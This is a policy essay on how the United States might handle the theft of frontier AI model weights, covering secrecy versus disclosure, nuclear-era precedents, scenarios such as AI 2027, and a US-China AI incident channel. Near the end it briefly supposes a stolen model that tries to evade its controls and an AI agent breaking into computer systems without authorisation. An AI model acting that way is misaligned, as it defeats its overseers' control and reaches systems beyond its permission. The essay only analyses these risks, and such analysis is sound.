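Distillation is an imperfect guide to how the United States would respond to stolen weights, mostly because distillation is easier to tolerate. Reuters notes that it is not illegal, that developers use it around the world, and that it can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities. Copying weights from a company's servers would give the thief the whole model and would normally involve a break-in or a disloyal employee, so China could hardly defend it as a normal commercial technique.

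Responsibility for a theft would probably also be clearer than responsibility for distillation. The agencies accused Chinese companies of distillation and said only that the government was probably aware of it. If Chinese intelligence officers stole a model, American hawks could blame the Chinese government directly.

American officials might still treat the theft as ordinary espionage, as they did with the personnel records. Developers might also be less eager to publicise it than distillation. Anthropic could present distillation as an abuse of its service, but a company that lost its weights would have to admit that its security had failed.

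The victim also has different options in the two cases. Distillation requires continued access to the victim's model, so a company can respond by closing accounts, checking identities or giving worse answers. A government can support these defences instead of retaliating, and most of the September advisory's recommendations were of this kind. After a theft, the thief already has the weights. Better security might prevent the next theft, but a president who wanted to respond to this one would have to punish the thief or try to disrupt its use of the copy. The pressure to retaliate for stolen weights, both inside and outside the government, may therefore be greater than the mild American response to distillation suggests.

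## Whether silence would slow the AI race

A government retaliates for the theft itself, but it races because of the capabilities the thief has gained. Silence would slow the race only if it kept news of the theft from people who would otherwise speed the race up.

### Five routes from a theft to a faster race

A theft could speed up the race in five ways:

1. The thief has a better model, so its own laboratories advance faster and may take more risks to reach the lead.
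2. Officials in the victim's government decide that their country's lead has shrunk, and press developers to rebuild it.
3. Legislators and voters demand faster development, more public money for AI or fewer rules.
4. Competing companies speed up, or cite the theft when they ask for looser regulation.
5. Third states start or enlarge their own programmes, or try to steal a model themselves.

Silence can only keep news of the theft from legislators, voters, other companies and other countries. The thief has the new capability whatever Washington announces, and silence doesn't change what the officials keeping the secret believe. How much it achieves depends on what the thief does with the copy.

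In case A, where the thief only studies the copy, silence can keep these outsiders almost completely unaware. But the officials who know about the theft can't be sure the thief is only studying the model. If they plan for the worst, they may race against research that isn't happening, and few people will be able to tell them they are overreacting.

In case B, where the thief uses the copy for its own research, silence hides the reason for its faster progress but not the progress.

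In case C, where the thief deploys the model visibly, companies and legislators will respond to what the model can do even if nobody recognises it as stolen, so silence hides only where the model came from.

### Hiding violations so that others keep the rules

The best argument that silence could slow a race comes from research on nuclear weapons by the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson. In *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018), they argue that publicity can also weaken a rule, in two ways, although people usually expect it to strengthen the rule because governments that expect exposure are less likely to cheat.

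A state that learns how many others are cheating may decide that the rule matters less than it thought, and that breaking it would do little harm to its reputation. Carnegie and Carson call this the pessimism mechanism. A state may also learn that a particular neighbour or enemy has become more dangerous, and break the rule to protect itself. They call this the threat mechanism.

#### The model

Their model has three states. A may break a rule, such as the ban on new nuclear arsenals. E, the enforcer, wants as many states as possible to comply, and can see what A does. B also values the rule but can't see what A does. The game has four steps:

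1. A decides whether to break the rule.
2. If A breaks it, E learns how severely it could punish A, then either exposes the violation or hides it.
3. If E exposes it, A either returns to the rule and escapes punishment, or carries on and accepts the punishment.
4. B decides whether to break the rule too.

B's choice depends on Ω, the value to B of its own compliance; b, what B would gain by breaking the rule if A had complied; and d, the extra security B would gain by breaking it if A had broken it too. Carnegie and Carson assume that d + b > Ω > b, so B would comply if it knew that A had complied, and break the rule if it knew that A had broken it. If B is unsure, it complies as long as b + μd < Ω, where μ is the probability B assigns to A having broken the rule.

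Suppose Ω = 5, b = 3 and d = 4. If E exposes a violation and A carries on, breaking the rule is worth 3 + 4 = 7 to B. That is more than Ω, so B breaks it too.

Now suppose that E values each complying state at 10, and that hiding a violation reduces its payoff by 1. If exposure would bring A back to the rule, E gets 20 by exposing the violation, because both states end up complying, and only 10 − 1 = 9 by hiding it. If A would keep violating the rule after exposure, B would stop complying too, so E gets 0 by exposing the violation and 9 by hiding it. But if B would comply whatever A did, E would still get 10 by exposing the violation. E therefore hides a violation only when exposure wouldn't bring A back to the rule and would lead B to break it.

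B knows all this, so it has to infer from E's silence whether A broke the rule. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that A had too little to gain from breaking the rule, and a 50 per cent chance that E could reverse a violation. E stays silent if A complied (60 per cent), or if A broke the rule and E couldn't reverse it (40 per cent × 50 per cent = 20 per cent). After hearing nothing, B puts the chance that A broke the rule at 20/80, or 25 per cent. Breaking the rule is then worth 3 + 0.25 × 4 = 4 to B, which is less than 5, so B complies.

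Silence stops working if B is suspicious enough. If there were only a 30 per cent chance that A had too little to gain from breaking the rule, the same calculation would put B's estimate of the chance of a violation at 54 per cent (35/65), and B would break the rule even without an announcement. An enforcer that reported everything it knew would avoid this problem, because its silence would mean that A had complied. But it would also have to report the violations it couldn't reverse.

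#### Israel's undeclared weapons

Carnegie and Carson tested their theory on 13 secret nuclear programmes, using declassified American documents. They found that the United States hid what it knew about five: those of Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa, and Iraq before 1990. It publicised the other eight, either because it expected to stop them or because it thought few other states would react. All 13 decisions fitted the theory, although the United States had other reasons to protect Pakistan.

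South Korea's case shows why a government might choose publicity. In 1975 American officials learned that South Korea was moving towards a nuclear weapon. They feared its neighbours would react, but South Korea depended heavily on American trade, aid and military protection. The United States warned other governments, leaked the story to newspapers, and threatened to cut its $225 million in annual military aid to South Korea. South Korea suspended its weapons programme in December 1976.

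Israel was much harder to stop. The United States threatened to reduce its support and offered aid and security guarantees, but Israel continued its nuclear program. By 1969 American officials had concluded that it had a nuclear weapon. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, wrote that the United States could not force Israel to destroy any devices it already had.

American officials worried about both reactions that Carnegie and Carson describe. Egypt and Syria might ask the Soviet Union for nuclear protection, and Arab states might later build weapons of their own. State Department planners also thought that countries outside the region that could build nuclear weapons would become more likely to do so and less likely to sign the new Non-Proliferation Treaty. In July 1969 Kissinger wrote that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself".

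Golda Meir, Israel's prime minister, visited Washington that September and reached an understanding with Nixon that Israel would not test or declare a nuclear weapon. In return, Nixon probably promised not to press Israel to give up its programme or join the treaty.

The secret leaked within a year. In July 1970 The New York Times reported that the United States assumed Israel had nuclear weapons or the parts for them. American planners had expected leaks but hoped enough doubt would remain to keep other countries from reacting. Some officials thought this could delay the spread of nuclear weapons by at least five to ten years.

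It is hard to tell whether secrecy slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. No Arab state has built one, but Iraq and Libya both tried, and the cost and difficulty may have held others back. The 13 cases, like Carson's count of wartime interventions, are better evidence of why governments hid things than of whether hiding them worked. The best evidence that it worked is an American intelligence assessment from the mid-1980s, which concluded that avoiding visible violations had reduced the damage to the system for containing nuclear weapons. However, the analysts were judging their own government's policy.

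American officials kept silent to protect the treaty, but also because they worried that other countries would hold the United States responsible for letting Israel build the bomb.

A stolen AI model would be harder to keep out of use than Israel's nuclear weapons. A nuclear weapon can deter an enemy without leaving storage, so Israel could promise not to test or declare one and still benefit from having it. A state that stole a model and promised not to use it would give up most of the model's value. If it promised only to keep quiet about the model, its research would still speed up.

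### Is there any restraint to protect?

No treaty limits how fast a country may develop AI or how capable its models may be. Without such a rule, the pessimism mechanism has little effect, because a government can't lose faith in restraint it never expected from others. In the model, Ω would be close to zero, and a state with anything to gain from racing would race whether or not it heard about a theft.

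The threat mechanism could still operate on a state that holds back from an AI programme simply because the programme would cost more than it was worth. Carnegie and Carson assume that b is positive. If b is instead −2 for such a state, with Ω at zero and d still at 4, the state will start racing once it thinks there is more than a 50 per cent chance that its rival has a dangerous model, since −2 + 0.5 × 4 = 0. News of a theft could push its estimate past that point, and silence could prevent this.

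But few states could join the race at the frontier. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) expect that only rich states that control data centres, chip factories and AI laboratories could afford to develop superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. They think the United States and its allies are best placed, and that China may be able to compete. Most third states could react to a theft by buying more chips or tightening their own security, but neither would do much to speed up the race between the two leaders.

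Third states might also react to a publicised theft by stealing models themselves. Every intelligence service would learn that a frontier model could be stolen and, if the thief went unpunished, that the risk was small. The United States and China agreed in 2015 not to steal commercial secrets by hacking, so there is at least a weak norm against such theft, which publicity could damage. Silence would probably do more to discourage imitators than to keep third states from racing.

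A bigger problem for the analogy is that the enforcer in Carnegie and Carson's model only wants others to comply and never considers breaking the rule itself. The United States had long had nuclear weapons by 1969, and an Israeli bomb did not threaten its position. In AI, the country deciding whether to hide the theft would be the victim, the leader of the race, and the country most likely to speed up.

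### Racing behind closed doors

Katzke and Futerman argue that governments developing superintelligence face a trust dilemma, in which each would prefer mutual restraint but will race if it believes the other is racing. The two governments' beliefs therefore matter more than the public's. A president who learns that China has stolen an American model has strong evidence that China wants the lead, and hiding the theft from voters does not restore her trust.

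Her officials could quietly ask a developer to start its next training run early, shorten the safety testing of a model meant for government use, or sign a classified contract for more computing power. American companies pay for most of their own AI development, so she would not need Congress to approve all of this spending.

Secrecy would make a larger programme harder to fund. In 2024 a congressional advisory body, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, recommended that Congress fund a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to race to artificial general intelligence. A president who wanted that much public money would have to give legislators a reason. She could point to China's general progress, but a theft would be more persuasive, and she could not use it as an argument while keeping it secret.

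Katzke and Futerman also doubt that any state could hide a superintelligence project, given the size of the effort. China would probably see new data centres and faster releases, and might learn more from spies. If China didn't know that the United States had discovered the theft, it could mistake the American response for an unprovoked attempt to win the race. It would then speed up too, while the public still knew nothing about the theft.

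#### What if the public wants to slow down?

Publicity about a theft would probably mostly increase the pressure to retaliate, but it might also lead the public to oppose racing. Many Americans believe that AI could hurt their job prospects, according to Hindustan Times' *Chips, theft and a shutdown* (2026). Some of them might see a theft as a reason to stop building models that the developers can't protect.

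Abiri (2025) makes an argument in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that such voters could use. He criticises the belief, which he calls the Regulation Sacrifice, that a country has to give up safety rules to stay ahead in AI. One of his objections is that leads don't last. He reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months, and asks why a country would give up lasting protections for a temporary advantage. A theft would strengthen this objection, because a rival could take in a day a model that a developer had spent a year building.

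However, the argument that the United States must race China on AI is already popular in Washington. In 2025 Congress considered, but did not pass, a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, and supporters warned that the United States would lose to China without it. OpenAI and Google also cited the race in their AI policy recommendations to the government. None of them needed a stolen model to make the case, so silence about a theft would deny them a new example but leave most of this pressure in place.

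If cautious voters and legislators would have outweighed the hawks, hiding the theft would make the race faster.

### When stolen progress looks home-grown

Silence can also make a rival look stronger than it is. Suppose Chinese developers start the year six months behind American developers and end it level with them because they stole a model. Someone who didn't know about the theft would conclude that the Chinese developers had made 18 months of progress in 12. If that pace continued, they would be six months ahead a year later. Someone who knew about the theft would expect them to stay level at best, unless the stolen model sped up their own research or they stole another.

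The explanation for a Chinese advance also affects which response makes sense. If Chinese researchers are advancing faster, an American who wants to keep the lead will want American researchers to speed up. If a spy took the model, better security would protect the next one, and speeding up without it would give the thief more to take. Silence is supposed to keep legislators, voters, competing companies and third states calm, but if they don't know about the theft, they can draw the wrong conclusion. The secrecy of the U-2 flights had a similar effect when it prevented Congress from seeing reassuring evidence about Soviet missiles.

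#### The alarm over GLM-5.2

A rival's progress can cause alarm without any theft of weights. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.AI released in June 2026, caused alarm even though nobody accused Z.AI of stealing weights to build it.

Zhipu AI's coding model was the first Chinese model to rank in the world's top three on a major benchmark, according to *China's Zhipu AI sparks new 'DeepSeek moment' with cost-effective coding model* (Shen, 2026). In early July, Geo News' *Inexpensive Chinese AI model is catching up with Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026) reported that the model cost about a sixth as much to run as leading closed American models. It ranked fifth on one general index of AI performance and second on a test of building websites.

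GLM-5.2 appeared during an argument about regulation. In June, the US government had ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to its two most capable models, after someone found a way to get dangerous information out of one of them. Anthropic could not easily check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models worldwide. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, said that GLM-5.2 was as good as the American models then available and concluded that "we cannot afford to do things that slow our companies down". The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June.

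The timing doesn't show that GLM-5.2 changed the government's mind, since Anthropic and the administration were already negotiating under pressure from customers who had lost access. But in his remark, Sacks clearly treated a rival's progress as a reason to remove a restriction that the government had justified on safety grounds.

Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) quoted a less alarmed observer, Pukar Hamal, the head of an AI security company, who said China still lacked the advanced chips and data to compete at the frontier. But Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, thought China might well have better models that it hadn't released. Observers who already suspect this could easily mistake a stolen model for one of China's own.

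#### Would the truth be reassuring?

Some evidence suggests that blaming a rival's progress on copying doesn't make people much less worried about it. The House Homeland Security Committee report blamed distillation for much of China's apparent progress, yet its foreword warned against assuming that Chinese models were still safely six months behind, especially in cybersecurity. The report's first set of recommendations was to build an American alternative to China's cheap, freely downloadable models, and measures to punish illicit extraction came fourth.

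That alternative isn't necessarily racing, because it can be pursued without being less cautious. The legislators were also responding to newer models than GLM-5.2. Even so, knowing that a rival had copied from American companies did not persuade them that the United States could relax.

Vice President JD Vance had drawn a similar conclusion in Paris in February 2025. Abiri quotes him warning that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". In the same speech, Vance said that some authoritarian governments had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their armies and intelligence services, so he evidently linked theft with the need for speed.

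Silence could therefore do harm by leading people to think the rival developed the model itself, but the harm may be small. If the theft were disclosed, people would learn that the rival was weaker at research than it seemed, and also that it had broken into an American company and might do so again. Some would find the second fact more alarming than the first.

### Theft in scenarios and simulation games

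Nobody has watched two governments respond to the theft of a frontier model, so researchers have written scenarios and run games about it. These structured guesses can show how a secret theft might speed up a race, but not how often thefts will happen, because their designers decide what the players can attempt and whether they succeed.

#### A race that the public doesn't see

In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, people who know about secret AI capabilities make most of the important decisions. OpenBrain, a fictional American company, has an unreleased model, Agent-2, that triples the pace of the company's algorithmic progress. The only people who know the model's full capabilities are the team behind it, the company's leaders and security staff, a few dozen American officials, and Chinese spies inside the company.

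In the scenario "AI 2027", China steals OpenBrain's model weights in February 2027. A monitoring system detects an unusual transfer, and the company's leaders tell the White House. The president orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, China's leading developer, but they do little damage. Military and intelligence officers join OpenBrain's security team, and both countries move forces around Taiwan. Voters play no part in this response.

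DeepCent uses the stolen model for research, as in case B. Meanwhile, OpenBrain builds a stronger model, Agent-3, and hides its existence from America's allies. New security rules push out some employees sympathetic to AI safety, because managers fear they will talk to outsiders. By August the White House is focused on winning the race. It tightens chip controls and makes plans to take over other American companies' data centres if China threatens the lead. China has an interest in arms control, but its approaches to American diplomats fail.

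The theft is only one cause of this, since the models are also improving extremely fast. But the scenario illustrates how officials could race without public pressure, and how secrecy could remove the people most likely to object. Third states have a very small role in the scenario. Russian spies routinely steal algorithmic secrets from American companies in it, but Russia has no major AI project that could use them.

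A related scenario, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, shows how outsiders could infer that a stolen model was home-grown. The Chinese company DeepCent is more than six months behind when China steals Agent-2. DeepCent adapts the model and prepares to release it as "Deep-1". Anyone unaware of the theft would see a Chinese company make up most of that gap with a single release.

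#### Forty-three games

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of a game called Intelligence Rising, played between September 2020 and July 2024. Players usually formed four teams, two representing governments and two representing technology companies. Each turn, a team divided its research effort among different kinds of AI and chose up to two other actions, such as passing a law or spying on a rival. Teams could keep their choices secret, and a facilitator decided the outcomes.

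The theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets was among the most common events. A race usually developed between the companies, which stressed safety when they talked to governments but often neglected it internally. Agreements to slow down were hard to reach, and players often deceived each other about whether they were keeping them. When one bloc was about to win, the losing side often used military force to stop it from deploying its most advanced AI.

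These findings rest on the memories of three facilitators, who also helped design the game and write the paper. They filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 sessions. Many players worked on AI or were training to, and five sessions took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI risk is common. These players may have expected a race and acted accordingly. Stealing is also easier in a game, where a player only has to say they are doing it and does not risk prison.

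Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't separate thefts of weights from thefts of algorithms, or compare public thefts with secret ones, so their games can't show whether silence slowed anyone down. Facilitators could test this in new games by staging the same theft in every session, announcing it to all the teams in half of them and telling only the victim's government in the rest. They could then compare how much each team cut its spending on safety. If the government and its companies sped up just as much when the theft was secret, publicity would matter less than what officials knew.

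## What silence costs, and disclosure to selected audiences

A government that hides a theft of model weights keeps the news from people who could have used it, including other likely victims and voters. It can instead tell only some of them, which may preserve part of the benefit of silence while doing less harm.

### Who pays for the silence

Silence may harm other AI developers first, because a thief has good reason to reuse a method that worked. Suppose the thief got in through a flaw in software that three other companies also use and, to take invented numbers, that each has a 10 per cent chance of losing its own weights over the next six months. The chance that at least one does is then 27 per cent (1 − 0.9³). If a warning cut each company's risk to 4 per cent, that chance would fall to about 12 per cent (1 − 0.96³).

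Allied governments might have the same hackers in their own networks. Those governments may also be less willing to share intelligence if they later discover that Washington knew and didn't tell them.

The thief could run the model without its safeguards and use it to find weaknesses in other people's software. A hospital or bank that knew a rival state had such a model might fix its systems faster.

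Silence also protects whoever let the theft happen. Customers can't ask the developer what went wrong, and legislators can't ask officials why they missed it. After the W-88 case became public, Congress reorganised the management of the nuclear laboratories, which it would have had much less reason to do if the theft had stayed secret.

Unless the victim retaliates secretly or complains in private, the thief pays nothing and may return, as the Americans did with the U-2.

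Voters can't properly judge a policy without knowing the real reason for it. If a president relaxes AI safety rules because of a secret theft, voters can still debate the rules, but nobody outside the government can ask whether better security would have been a wiser response.

### Does naming the thief deter it?

Florian Egloff argues in *Public Attribution of Cyber Intrusions* (2020) that governments name attackers partly to influence audiences other than the attacker. An accusation tells other states what the accuser considers unacceptable, and Egloff thinks it may also deter attacks on its own. Publishing technical details may force the hackers to replace their tools and make it easier for allies to join in sanctions.

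Egloff and Max Smeets are more cautious in *Publicly Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2021). They argue that more public attribution isn't always better, and that a government should have a consistent goal but weigh the risks case by case.

The best evidence that naming works comes from Chinese hacking in the mid-2010s. *Red Line Drawn* (2016), a report by the security company FireEye, found that successful break-ins by China-based groups had been falling since mid-2014. The decline began soon after American prosecutors charged five Chinese officers, and more than a year before Obama and Xi reached their agreement on commercial hacking. FireEye thought public exposure and American pressure had contributed, but so had Xi's military reforms. It could also count only the break-ins it detected, so some of the decline may have been better concealment.

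Other accusations seem to have changed little. In February 2018 the American and British governments blamed the Russian military for NotPetya, a cyberattack that had spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. Four years later, Western governments blamed Russia for disrupting a satellite network as it invaded Ukraine. In July 2021 the United States and its allies accused China over break-ins to Microsoft's email servers, but by late 2024 American officials were blaming Chinese hackers for breaking into several American telephone companies. The accusations over distillation did not stop the practice either.

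These cases don't show what would have happened without the accusations, and governments probably name the most persistent attackers most often. Still, naming a thief is likely to deter the theft of weights less than it deters ordinary commercial hacking. One successful copy could save the thief hundreds of millions of dollars in development costs, and embarrassment is minor by comparison. A threat of sanctions would probably be a stronger deterrent, and the government can make it privately.

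Building a norm may be a better reason to speak. An accusation could establish that the 2015 agreement against stealing commercial secrets covers model weights. But Carnegie and Carson's work suggests that an accusation without a penalty could weaken that rule. The United States might also regret promoting the rule if Chinese developers took the lead and American spies wanted to copy their models.

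Naming the thief doesn't have to end diplomacy. In September, China's foreign ministry called for more cooperation on AI even as it objected to the distillation accusations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

### May a leader deceive the public to avoid a wider conflict?

Winter-Levy raises this question about Carson's theory but doesn't answer it. One defence is that voters want to be safe as well as informed. They already accept that governments hide troop movements and the names of spies. Many might also agree in advance to let leaders hide a rival's provocation if publicity could start a war.

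A problem with this defence is that the leader who decides whether the danger is serious enough to justify silence also benefits from silence if her own administration failed to protect the weights. Voters can't tell whether she is keeping quiet because of the danger or to hide the failure, and she may not be sure herself.

The defence also assumes that the leader is more cautious than the public. But in Goddard's roundtable, Schuessler points out that the liberal tradition assumes leaders tend to be more willing to fight than the public, and that democratic institutions restrain them by giving the public a say. He suggests that the realists George Kennan and Hans Morgenthau may have been right that the public is too dovish in peacetime and too hawkish in wartime. A theft of model weights would probably happen in peacetime, so if Kennan and Morgenthau were right, the public would be more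 likely to restrain the president than to push her into a fight.

#### Withholding and lying

A president who declines to comment withholds a fact from voters, but they know that governments keep secrets and can allow for that. If she falsely says that nobody has stolen any weights, voters may act on that belief, and her later statements become less credible, including any she might need to calm a crisis. In 1960 the United States claimed that its downed U-2 spy plane had been studying the weather, which let Khrushchev expose a lie as well as an overflight.

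If the president denies every false rumour of a theft, her refusal to comment on a true one will confirm it. To keep a theft secret without lying, she would have to refuse to comment on all such rumours, starting before any theft had occurred.

#### Temporary and permanent secrecy

Temporary secrecy is easier to defend because voters can still judge the decision later. But Americans learned about the Soviet pilots in Korea long after Truman and Eisenhower had left office, too late for voters to hold either man responsible. Even a short delay can matter if it includes an election. A president who learned of a theft in September of an election year and hid it until December would have kept it from voters when they most needed to know, whatever her motive.

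Rachel Myrick's survey experiments in *Why So Secretive?* (2020) suggest that Americans care more about whether a foreign policy succeeds than about whether the government kept it secret. If so, the backlash after a leak would depend heavily on how the policy had turned out. That puts a president who hides a theft at risk, because the secret is especially likely to come out once the thief has deployed the model, when her policy will look like a failure.

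Myrick's results also can't show whether the secrecy is justified, because voters who forgive a secret that worked still had no chance to object to it beforehand.

The democratic objection is strong against lying and against secrecy with no end date, but much weaker against a president who refuses to comment for a few months to avoid a specific danger, as long as someone who doesn't work for her knows about the theft and can object.

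### Telling some people and not others

The table compares five options between full secrecy and a public accusation.

| Option | Who learns what | Escalation benefit that survives | Cost that falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private protest | The thief's government learns that the victim knows | The public stays unaware, and the thief can back down without humiliation | The thief is less likely to assume it can return |
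| Classified briefing | Some legislators learn of the theft and the response | The wider public adds no pressure | People outside the administration can scrutinise it |
| Confidential warning | Other laboratories and allies learn how the thief got in | Nearly all of it, if the warning doesn't mention the theft | Others are less exposed to the same attack |
| Disclosure without naming the state | The public learns of the theft but not officially who did it | Some doubt about whom to punish, and no official challenge to the thief | The developer and officials have to explain the security failure |
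| Delayed publication | Everyone learns everything, but later | All of it until publication, and perhaps a milder reaction afterwards | Voters can eventually judge the decision |

A private protest is the only one of these options in which the government directly tells the thief it has been caught without telling the public. It needs to be backed by a threat. In 2015 the prospect of sanctions brought a Chinese delegation to Washington, while the private warning about distillation in Chengdu produced no firm commitment. The president could threaten to publish the evidence if the thief tried again, but she would have to be willing to face the public reaction. A protest does nothing to help other developers, and it may expose a source.

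Closed briefings can reassure hawkish legislators, as Carson suggests, but only if there is a secret response to show them. Briefing more people also raises the risk of a leak. If each person has a 1 per cent chance of leaking in a year, the same guess as before, briefing eight legislators adds about an 8 per cent chance of a leak, and briefing 40 adds about 33 per cent. American law already lets a president limit notice of the most sensitive covert actions to eight congressional leaders, half of them from the other party. Those leaders could object and ask awkward questions in private, but they couldn't take the argument to voters.

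A confidential warning can leave out most of what happened. Other laboratories need to know how the thief got in, but not what was stolen or who stole it. The government could send them details of the software flaw and the attackers' servers as a routine security notice. This would greatly reduce one of the main harms of silence, which is that other laboratories remain exposed to the same attack, while revealing very little. It would also avoid telling competitors that a rival state has a frontier model, since knowing this might lead them to speed up. The drawback is that security staff receive many routine notices and may not act on this one quickly.

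Allies may need to know more, especially if they could help find the copy or join in sanctions. But each government that learns of the theft adds people who could leak it.

Disclosing the theft without naming the state gives up most of the secrecy. Anonymous officials named China soon after the theft of the personnel records became public, and people would probably suspect China of stealing a frontier model even without a leak. But Hedgecock and Sukin's experiment suggests that uncertain attribution reduces support for retaliation. Chinese leaders would also not have to answer an official accusation. The developer may resist this option because it exposes the developer's failure more than the thief's conduct.

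Delayed publication worked reasonably well after the al-Kibar strike, which American officials described seven months later. But a president could keep finding reasons to wait, so someone else should have to approve each extension, as the SEC does when a listed company wants to delay its announcement beyond 120 days.

The government could combine these options. It might send the technical warning within days, then brief the congressional leaders and protest to Beijing once it was confident who was responsible. It could publish the rest after six months, or sooner if the thief deployed the model. An earlier announcement would make more sense if the thief seemed likely to use the model against hospitals or other targets that needed time to prepare.

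Wasil and colleagues treat the theft of a powerful model's weights by a foreign actor as one of three AI emergencies the government should plan for. They recommend formal plans with agreed triggers for action, and regular drills. A plan for theft could specify who should learn what and when, so that a president would not have to invent the rules just after a theft, when she would have the most to gain from hiding her administration's mistakes.

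### Could the US–China incident channel carry a complaint?

A private protest to Beijing needs a channel, and the US and China recently agreed to create a new one. At talks in New York on 20 September 2026, Treasury secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the talks did not cover chip export controls. After Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents and a separate dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

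InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that the announcement gave no starting date and did not specify which incidents would qualify or what each side would share. Bessent had said the next step was to agree on protocols for the most serious threats. His examples in Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit* were uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state actors, not one government stealing from the other.

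#### What has happened since

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. A further round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

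The leaders apparently did not discuss the suspected espionage around Nvidia in Shenzhen, although it had been in the news for weeks. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Trump said he had not raised it with Xi. If the two leaders preferred to avoid a public spying case, their officials might hesitate to bring a secret one into a new channel. But the administration tightened the rules on China's access to chips that same week, so its silence in the meeting didn't mean it was doing nothing.

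#### Why theft is a poor fit

An American official could presumably use the channel to complain about stolen weights, since the two governments have published no rule against it, but it would be a poor choice for most thefts. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge, said the channel would probably need dedicated technical staff. Those on the Chinese side might know nothing about an operation by their own intelligence services. A complaint would then spread the secret without necessarily reaching the people who ordered the theft.

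Using the channel to make accusations could also damage it. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, argued in The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that the two governments don't need to trust each other to use the channel, only to recognise that they share some vulnerabilities. Accusations would weaken that basis for cooperation, and Chinese officials might then be slower to answer when an AI agent was out of control.

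Earlier contacts have been fragile. According to the same article, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, notes that the two countries held an official AI dialogue in May 2024 and then went more than two years without another.

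Two kinds of theft would suit the channel better. The first is theft by an AI agent. Triolo considers an agent's unauthorised access to computer systems in either country a likely reason to use the channel. The United States could report that an agent apparently operating from China had broken into an American company. China could then shut the agent down and call the break-in an accident, whether or not it was one. That would give Chinese leaders a way out, much as Israel's silence gave Assad one.

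The second is the theft of a model that is dangerous to whoever runs it. The developer might know that the model tries to evade its controls in ways the thief hasn't noticed. The United States could send a safety warning about the model without accusing anyone of having a copy. The warning might prevent an accident and would hint to the thief that the United States knew about the theft. It would also help the thief use the model safely.

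For an ordinary theft, Bessent could speak directly to He Lifeng, the Chinese vice premier who leads the talks, or intelligence officials could pass on the message. Either route would involve fewer people. But Triolo also said both governments would first need to require major AI companies to report serious incidents. An American developer may have no legal duty to tell its own government about a theft that injured nobody, so officials might not know it had happened.
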